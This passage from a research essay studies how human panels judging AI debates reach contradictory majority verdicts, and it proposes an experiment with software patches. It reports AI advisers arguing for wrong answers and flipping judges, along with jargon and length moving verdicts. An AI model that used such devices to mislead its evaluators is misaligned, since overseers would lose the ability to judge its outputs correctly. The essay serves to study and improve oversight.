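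Before the debate, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 64.2 percent for the mainstream group and 62.0 percent for the sceptics. In Carro and colleagues' single-judge debates, the corresponding figures were 62 percent for grounded judges and 20 percent for erroneous ones. The difference probably comes from the questions. Carro and colleagues wrote each false statement to fit the false general belief, so people with that belief tended to make the same mistake. Rahman and colleagues used claims from an existing fact-checking dataset, on which a person's general outlook was a poor guide to the answer. A developer can't tell whether evaluators will share errors by asking only about their general views, and needs to test them on the kind of question they will judge.

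Evaluators can also go wrong together because they hear only one side. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the correct answer half the time. Judges switched to the wrong answer in 71 of the 140 sessions in which they began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. A majority vote among three evaluators would offer little protection if they all read the same misleading advice. Debate reduced this risk for people with mainstream views, who changed from right to wrong in 8.6 percent of debate sessions, compared with 22.9 percent of adviser sessions. For sceptics, the overall pattern of changes did not differ significantly between the two methods.

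A third source of shared error is the AI output itself. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 UK freelancers to answer questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer written by GPT-4 and could check it online. Half also received questions from the same model to guide their research, but this gave no overall advantage. In both groups, participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

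An earlier experiment in the same paper tested short debates, in which people saw one argument for each possible answer. GPT-3.5, the model that helped them, was right 75 percent of the time on its own. People who could only chat with it were right 69 percent of the time, and those who also saw the two arguments were right 73 percent of the time. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates with several turns, and both models date from 2023. But their results suggest that if every evaluator on a panel starts from the same AI answer and tends to trust it, adding evaluators mostly repeats that answer.

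Judges can also share a weakness for certain styles of argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each judged one AI debate about a detective story. Devices such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

These experiments identify causes of shared error but don't measure how often two judges of the same debate both reach the wrong verdict. Rahman and colleagues ran 448 debate sessions on at most 121 claims, so the average claim had nearly four judges. But each judge asked her own questions, so judges of the same claim read different debates.

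### Whether discussion removes the dilemma

Discussion could keep evaluators' majority votes from contradicting each other even if it doesn't make the evaluators more accurate. They can still disagree, as long as discussion produces what List calls unidimensional alignment. This means the evaluators can be placed in a single left-to-right order so that, on every claim, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other.

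A panel judging the patch is aligned exactly when at least one of three opinions has no supporters: that the patch has no fault, that it only breaks something, or that it only leaves the bug in place. If all three have supporters, no order works, as with Ana, Ben and Cleo, and the dilemma can arise. Evaluators who think the patch has both faults never cause a problem, because they can always be placed at the far end of the order or between the two groups that each see one fault.

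Alignment may arise naturally if one premise is much easier to accept than the other. Suppose everyone who thinks the patch breaks nothing else also thinks it fixes the bug. The evaluators then differ only in how strict they are, so they can line up from most lenient to strictest.

Discussion can also produce alignment. If Ben shows Ana the feature that fails, she may come to share his view that the patch fixes the bug but breaks something. The panel then accepts P by two to one, rejects Q by two to one and rejects C unanimously. These judgments are consistent even though Cleo still disagrees with the others about both premises.

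But discussion can also create a dilemma. Suppose Ana and Ben hold their original views, but Cleo at first thinks the patch has both faults. The majorities accept P and reject both Q and C, which is consistent. Ana then convinces Cleo that the patch breaks nothing else. Cleo now holds her view from the opening example, so the majorities accept P and Q but reject C, which is inconsistent. If Ana is right about the patch, the panel has become inconsistent because Cleo became more accurate.

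The best evidence that discussion helps comes from research on political preferences. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) studied deliberative polls, in which a sample of citizens reads balanced information about an issue and discusses it in small groups. They measured how close people's rankings of policies were to *single-peakedness*, a condition that prevents Condorcet cycles. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed in a line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Participants' rankings were closer to this pattern after deliberation. The change was larger on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, and it didn't come only from people agreeing more about which policy was best.

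This supports the idea that discussion can give disagreement a common structure. But the participants were ranking policies they preferred, and they had far more time than most evaluators have. A left-to-right order of policies is also easier to imagine than an order of opinions about two unrelated faults in a program. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, only 13 of the 127 people who talked to each other changed their answers. If discussions about a patch changed as few minds, most dilemmas would probably remain. Their experiment can't test this directly, because any panel that answers a single yes-or-no question is already aligned.

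Conformity could remove a dilemma without anyone learning anything. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo discuss one claim at a time, and whoever is outvoted gives in. If they begin with P, Cleo accepts it, then Ben accepts Q, and all three conclude that the patch is ready. If they begin with C, Ana gives in and all three conclude that it isn't ready, though she has to abandon P or Q to stay consistent. The verdict now depends on the order of discussion instead of the choice between premise-based and verdict-only voting, and the final record doesn't show the original conflict.

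Some of the language models behaved this way. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that didn't have to reach a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. It is unknown whether people would conform as much when discussing a patch, so a developer who wants evaluators to talk should collect their forms both before and after the discussion.

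### How people choose a voting method

A panel that still has a contradiction after discussion might choose its own voting method, but in Bonnefon's experiments positive or negative wording could reverse such choices. For example, a form could ask whether the patch fixes the bug, breaks nothing else and is ready, or whether it leaves the bug in place, breaks something and should be held back. Changing the wording would reverse all of Ana, Ben and Cleo's answers, and therefore the majorities, but premise-based voting would still lead to merging and verdict-only voting to rejection. Someone with a settled view about which method is better should therefore choose the same one under either wording.

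If changing the wording changes the choice, the panel's preference is a poor guide to which procedure is fairer or more accurate. Bonnefon studied which procedures people endorse, but a popular procedure can still give wrong answers. To learn which procedure gives more correct verdicts on AI debates, researchers need debates where they know the correct answers for both the premises and the verdict.

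### A test of the dilemma

The published voting results can't show a conflict between premises and a verdict. Carro and colleagues asked each judge to choose between two statements, and a single majority vote on that choice can't be inconsistent. They also asked about a general claim, but only before the debate. Even if they had asked again afterwards, majority voting among consistent judges would not have produced a contradiction between two claims linked by a simple implication.

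Their data suggest that judges may not be consistent. Before the debate, people's specific answers matched their general beliefs only 67 percent of the time. Not every mismatch is a contradiction, since someone can know that supersonic aircraft exist and still be wrong about American policy. But a person who denies that anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft can't consistently accept that a ban constrained an existing market for supersonic flights. The theory assumes consistent evaluators, so a test of the dilemma has to check whether they are.

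A suitable test could use software patches whose faults, if any, are known. Equal numbers would have no fault, only break something, only leave the bug in place, or do both. Two AI systems would debate whether each patch is ready. They could argue freely in half of the debates and would have to give equal space to P and Q in the other half. Comparing the two formats would show whether judges learn too little about one premise when a debate concentrates on the other.

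At least three people would independently read each transcript and answer questions about P, Q and C, with the definition of "ready" in front of them. Half would answer the question about C first. Another group would judge only C, to test Pettit's suggestion that people think more carefully when they have to vote on the premises. The researchers could also use both positive and negative wording.

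They would then compare each judge's answer on C with the one that follows from that judge's answers on P and Q, to distinguish a discursive dilemma from ordinary mistakes in reasoning. If all three judges accept both premises but reject the patch, the majority votes contradict each other, but so do each judge's own answers.

Written reasons would help explain the conflicts. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues recommend recording each judge's decision and reasons alongside the full debate and its evidence, which they say existing datasets rarely combine. Reasons alone wouldn't be enough, because a judge who mentions only a broken feature may have no recorded opinion about the bug.

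The number of debates needed depends on the question. If judges each have a 0.6 chance of being right on each premise and make independent mistakes, panels of three would contradict themselves in about 9 percent of debates. With 200 debates and 600 judgments, researchers could estimate that rate to within about four percentage points. A study of that size would be only slightly larger than the experiments of Carro and colleagues.

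Finding out which voting method is more accurate would take much more data, because the two methods give different verdicts only when a contradiction occurs. Under the same assumptions, premise-based voting would be right in 36 percent of those cases and verdict-only voting in 64 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 98 contradictions, which would take roughly 1,100 debates and 3,400 judgments.

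Researchers could get more panels from the same debates by recruiting eleven judges for each debate. Eleven people can form 165 different groups of three, but these groups share members, so they are not 165 independent panels. The extra judges would still help researchers measure shared errors and compare panels of different sizes.

Some of the panels could then discuss the debate and fill in the form again. The researchers would count how many panels became aligned, how many developed a new contradiction, and whether the judges who changed their minds moved towards the truth. They could also vary the order in which panels discuss P, Q and C. If, after reading the same debates, panels that begin with the premises approve more patches than panels that begin with the verdict, the order of discussion is affecting the result.
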